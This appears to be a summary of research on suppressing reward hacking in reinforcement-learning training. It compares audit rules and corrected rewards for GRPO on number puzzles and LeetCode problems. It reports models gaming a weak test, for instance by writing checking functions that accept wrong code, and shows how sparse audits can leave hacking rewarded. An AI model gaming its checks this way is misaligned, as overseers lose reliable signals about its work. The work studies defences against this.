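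As one reward in a group of K becomes more negative, its normalised advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K and every other advantage approaches +1/√K. Li and colleagues call this saturation. For eight outputs the limits are −2.47 and +0.35, so the caught hack at −2.42 has almost reached its limit. If p were 0.05, a caught hack would receive −38.8 instead of −5.94, but its advantage would barely change, so the larger penalty could not make up for the rarer checks. Li and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to any penalty. In this group at p = 0.05, it implies an average push of at least +0.29, so no penalty for caught hacks could make the push negative.

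The larger divisor also weakens the judge's signal about the rest of the group. The advantages of an accepted and a rejected output differ by 1.87 when the expert catches nothing, but by only 0.42 among the remaining outputs when the expert catches one hack. This difference would shrink in the same way when the judge correctly separates good answers from bad ones.

The checks still help despite saturation. If the expert checked this whole group with probability 0.28 and gave caught hacks an unweighted −0.8, the average push would be +0.206, so the weighted rewards do better even after the division. Frequent enough checks can also make the average push negative. In a group with one hack and one honest failure, the hack's advantage is +0.71 if uncaught and −0.71 if caught, so the average is negative whenever the expert checks more than half of such hacks.

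A training comparison, with one run for each version, is consistent with this analysis. Both runs started from a model whose outputs were about 25% hacks. In the last ten of 40 steps, hacks made up 0.82% of outputs when the corrected reward was used without the division, and 19.06% with it. However, the share of correct outputs was slightly higher with the division, at 42.5% compared with 38.7%.

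Another experiment shows that the division by σ makes it matter whether the expert checks outputs singly or in groups. The researchers trained a model on programming problems, checked 40% of accepted outputs and gave caught hacks −11.5. Without the division, checking single outputs and checking whole groups would give the same average gradient. With it, the share of hacks late in training was 39 points lower in one seed and 32 points lower in another when the expert checked single outputs. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run.)

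### Clipping rewards and gradients

A trainer may clip rewards because a single −19 can dominate a batch. The hack in the earlier example is checked with probability 0.05 and receives −19 if checked and +1 if not, so its average reward is 0. If the trainer clips rewards at a minimum of −5, the average becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = +0.70.

Capping high rewards lowers the average reward for good answers that the judge underrates. An answer with a judge score of 0 and a verdict of 1 receives 0 if unchecked and +20 if checked, for an average of 1. A cap of +5 reduces that average to 0.25. With both caps in place, training favours the hack over the good answer.

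In return, the cap at −5 cuts the variance of the hack's reward from 19 to 1.71. For the average reward of n such hacks, the expected squared error is 19/n without the cap and 0.49 + 1.71/n with it, so the cap reduces this error when a batch contains up to 35 such hacks. But the random errors tend to cancel over many batches, while the bias of +0.70 favours the hack in every batch. Raising p limits the size of the rewards without adding bias. At p = 0.2, this hack never receives less than −4, so the cap would have no effect.

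Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm on which GRPO builds, clips the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the output. With the usual limit of 0.2, an output with a negative advantage stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by more than 20%, and an output with a positive advantage stops raising it after a rise of more than 20%. The clip has no effect at the first update on a batch, because no probability has changed yet. In later updates on the same batch, it can cut off part of a large correction.

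Many trainers also limit the length of the whole gradient. Large corrections tend to produce long gradients, so this limit mostly shortens the updates that contain them. Adam, a common optimiser, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A large correction increases that divisor, which reduces the correction's own effect and makes the next steps smaller.

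Lemma 1 therefore applies to the gradient, but not to the change in weights after gradient clipping and Adam. Li and colleagues used both, along with PPO's clip, in their Countdown-Code runs, and the corrected reward still reduced late hacking to below 1% in all three seeds.

### Correcting the advantages of a whole group

Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman proposed a correction that keeps the division by σ, in an October 2026 blog post called *Audit the group, not the patch*. The trainer corrects the normalised advantages instead of the rewards:

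1. The trainer computes the normalised advantages A from the judge's scores.
2. A weighted coin selects the group for an audit with probability q.
3. If the coin selects the group, the expert checks every output that the judge accepted.
4. The trainer recomputes the normalised advantages using the verdicts, which gives A*.
5. The trainer uses the corrected advantages A + (Z/q)(A* − A), where Z is 1 for an audited group and 0 otherwise.

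This has the same form as the weighted correction suggested earlier for CARE. The trainer does each division by σ before applying the weight 1/q, so the corrected advantage averages exactly A*, the full-audit value. In the group with four hacks and four failures, a hack has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit. At q = 0.28, an audit changes it to 0.94 − 1.87/0.28 = −5.75. The average over audited and unaudited cases is −0.94, the same as in a full audit.

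The variance, (1/q − 1)(A* − A)², also has the same form as before. The trainer has to switch off the training software's own normalisation, because a second division would bring saturation back. The expert also has to return every verdict in the group, since each one affects σ and therefore all the advantages in A*.

According to Li and colleagues, the blog post measured how noisy several corrections were on stored attempts by coding agents, with a full test suite as the expert, but did not train a model. Li and colleagues tested the group correction in training.

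### A biased rule with less noise

Li and colleagues compared both unbiased corrections with a "low-pass" rule, which is biased but meant to reduce noise. Under this rule, the expert checks whole groups, starting with those in which the judge accepted the fewest outputs, until the budget runs out. A caught hack in Countdown-Code receives −0.8, with no 1/p weight.

The order matters because an uncaught hack gets the largest advantage when few other outputs are accepted. In a group of eight with no malformed outputs, a hack's normalised advantage is +2.47 if it is the only accepted output, +0.94 if it is one of four, and +0.35 if it is one of seven. Catching a hack in a group with few accepted outputs therefore usually removes more of the push towards hacking.

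The researchers prove that the low-pass rule minimises the average push on hacks among rules that audit whole groups, choose those groups by the number of accepted outputs and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check never becomes more valuable as the number of accepted outputs rises.

The rule is biased because groups with many accepted outputs often have no chance of being checked. But its reward never falls below −0.8 in Countdown-Code, whereas the corrected reward can reach −5.94.

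The penalty is below the 0.2 for an honest failure because, if caught hacks also received 0.2, every output in the example group would have the same reward after a full audit. All the advantages would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from being caught. With a penalty of −0.8, which is as far below 0.2 as 1.2 is above it, the audit exactly reverses the original advantages.

This choice also affects unbiased rules, because it sets the value they give on average. With the corrected reward, the hack rate late in training was 14.73% when the target was 0.2 and 0.82% when it was −0.8, based on one run for each target.

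### Both unbiased corrections cost accuracy on number puzzles

For the main Countdown-Code comparison, the researchers trained all three billion weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 40 steps. Each step used 32 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, with the same 28% budget and −0.8 target as above. They fixed the main measure and decision rule for each comparison before starting its runs. They tested the final models on 1,000 new puzzles, with eight answers to each.

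The table shows the difference in accuracy from the low-pass rule with the same seed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | −6.1 (−7.4 to −4.7) | −11.8 (−13.2 to −10.5) | −7.3 (−8.7 to −6.1) |
| Group correction, equal probabilities | −8.0 (−9.3 to −6.7) | −11.5 (−13.1 to −10.0) | −10.0 (−11.4 to −8.6) |
| Group correction, reallocated | −1.2 (−2.5 to +0.1) | – | – |
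| Full audit | +2.1 (+0.7 to +3.6) | 0.0 (−1.2 to +1.3) | −2.2 (−3.4 to −1.0) |

Both unbiased corrections suppressed hacking. In the last ten steps, hacks made up less than 1% of outputs with the corrected reward and between 0.35% and 2.19% with the equal-probability group correction. But the models solved fewer new puzzles. In seed 2, the low-pass rule reached about 52% accuracy, compared with 41% for the corrected reward.

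The intervals reflect variation between puzzles but not between training runs. Across the three seeds, the corrected reward fell short by an average of 8.4 points (p = 0.04). This is moderate evidence from so few runs, though both corrections did worse in every seed.

The division by σ does not explain why the corrected reward did worse than the low-pass rule. The low-pass runs divided by σ, while the corrected-reward runs omitted the division, as Lemma 1 requires. But in the two seeds where the researchers also tested the low-pass rule without the division, its lead over the corrected reward grew to 14.0 and 9.4 points.

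Answers cut off at the length limit do not explain it either. The corrected reward left between 3.3% and 13.9% of test answers unfinished, compared with at most 1.6% for the low-pass rule. But when the researchers doubled the limit and let the model continue, only 9 of 1,779 unfinished answers were correct.

The group correction has the same average update as the full audit, which stayed within about two points of the low-pass rule in every seed. The group correction must therefore have lost accuracy because of the noise in its estimates, not because of its average update. The low-pass rule made about 1,400 checks per run, 28% as many as the full audit.

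Changing which groups the expert checked recovered most of the loss. To reduce variance, as in Neyman allocation, the reallocated version gave groups with fewer accepted outputs a higher audit probability, with a floor of 10%. Dividing each group's correction by its audit probability kept the correction unbiased. In the one seed tested, reallocation raised accuracy by 6.8 points over equal probabilities (interval 5.4 to 8.1).

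The reallocated run made 1,498 checks, but the researchers had chosen its probabilities using 5,250 earlier verdicts. The total, 6,748, exceeds the 5,089 checks in the full audit with the same seed. The reallocation would save checks only if the trainer could reuse the probabilities in other runs or learn them from far fewer verdicts.

It is unclear which part of the noise reduces accuracy. One possible source is the randomness in which hack gets caught when a group contains several. In a test of a single update on programming problems, the researchers shuffled the advantages among the hacks in each group. For a rule that audits only part of a group, this typically changed the update's effect on hacking by about one or two times the average effect, depending on how they sampled the outputs. Rules that audit whole groups don't have this noise, but one of them, the group correction, lost as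 much accuracy as the corrected reward, so this noise can't be the only cause.

### On programming problems the group correction held up

The second environment used LeetCode programming problems and Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. The researchers trained a small set of added weights for 40 steps, with 16 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. The weak test could run a checking function that the model had written, so the model could pass by writing one that accepted wrong code. The researchers used the problem's real test suite as the expert and ran it on about a third of the outputs that the weak test accepted. The target reward was −2.5 for a caught hack, 0.5 for an honest failure and 3.5 for a pass.

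All these runs divided by σ. The table shows the percentage of hacks in the last ten steps, starting from about 24%.

| Rule | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 53.40 | – | – |
| Random outputs, unweighted penalty | 45.62 | 49.92 | 55.78 |
| Random groups, unweighted penalty | 36.33 | 51.68 | 45.00 |
| Low-pass rule | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Group correction | 0.12 | 3.44 | 0.16 |

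Checking random outputs with an unweighted penalty barely helped. This method is naive substitution with an especially low reward for hacks. The low-pass rule used the same penalty but made about half as many checks, because fewer outputs were accepted once hacking stopped.

The group correction did about as well as the low-pass rule in two of the three seeds and slightly worse in the third. On 353 held-out problems, the largest difference in accuracy between the two methods was one point, and every interval included zero. These results are weak evidence that the noise did no harm, because accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed even when hacking was widespread.

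With fewer checks, the low-pass rule's bias mattered more than its low noise. When the expert checked only 10% of accepted outputs, the low-pass rule ended with 40.2% and 45.0% hacks in two seeds, while the group correction ended with 0.82% in its single run at that budget. At 20%, the low-pass rule worked again, ending with 0.12% and 0.27% hacks.

At the 10% budget, the low-pass rule audited too few groups to outweigh the push from the unaudited ones. Multiplying its corrections by 3.1 reduced late hacking to 0.04% in one run. Lowering the penalty to −11.5 instead reduced hacks to about 2% of outputs around the middle of the run, but they rose to 10.2% by the end and to 44.9% within ten more steps when training continued.

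The sign of the push at the starting model was a good guide to whether a rule would work. Before 16 of the runs, the researchers used it to predict whether late hacking would fall below 2% or stay at 10% or more. Thirteen predictions were correct, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. The researchers scored another 23 runs without advance predictions, and the sign matched the outcome in 33 of all 39 runs.

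The size of the push was a poor guide for choosing between rules. In one LeetCode pilot, a rule designed to make the push more negative did so throughout training, but ended with 47.81% hacks, compared with 31.25% for the low-pass rule. A trainer could therefore use the push's sign to reject a checking plan before training, but would need short training runs to choose among the remaining plans.

Li and colleagues list several limits on their results. They tested only two environments, with small models and 40 steps of training that began after hacking was already common, so they don't know whether hacking would return in longer runs. Most of their secondary comparisons had only one or two seeds. Their main training measures also didn't show a drift towards longer answers that had occurred.

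In both environments, the researchers used a cheap program as the expert and assumed it was reliable. They didn't test an expensive or imperfect expert, and they warn that training would push the model towards any errors the expert misses. The low-pass rule checks only accepted outputs, so it would never find good outputs that a judge wrongly rejects. The experiments don't show the effect of this because their judges never rejected a correct answer.
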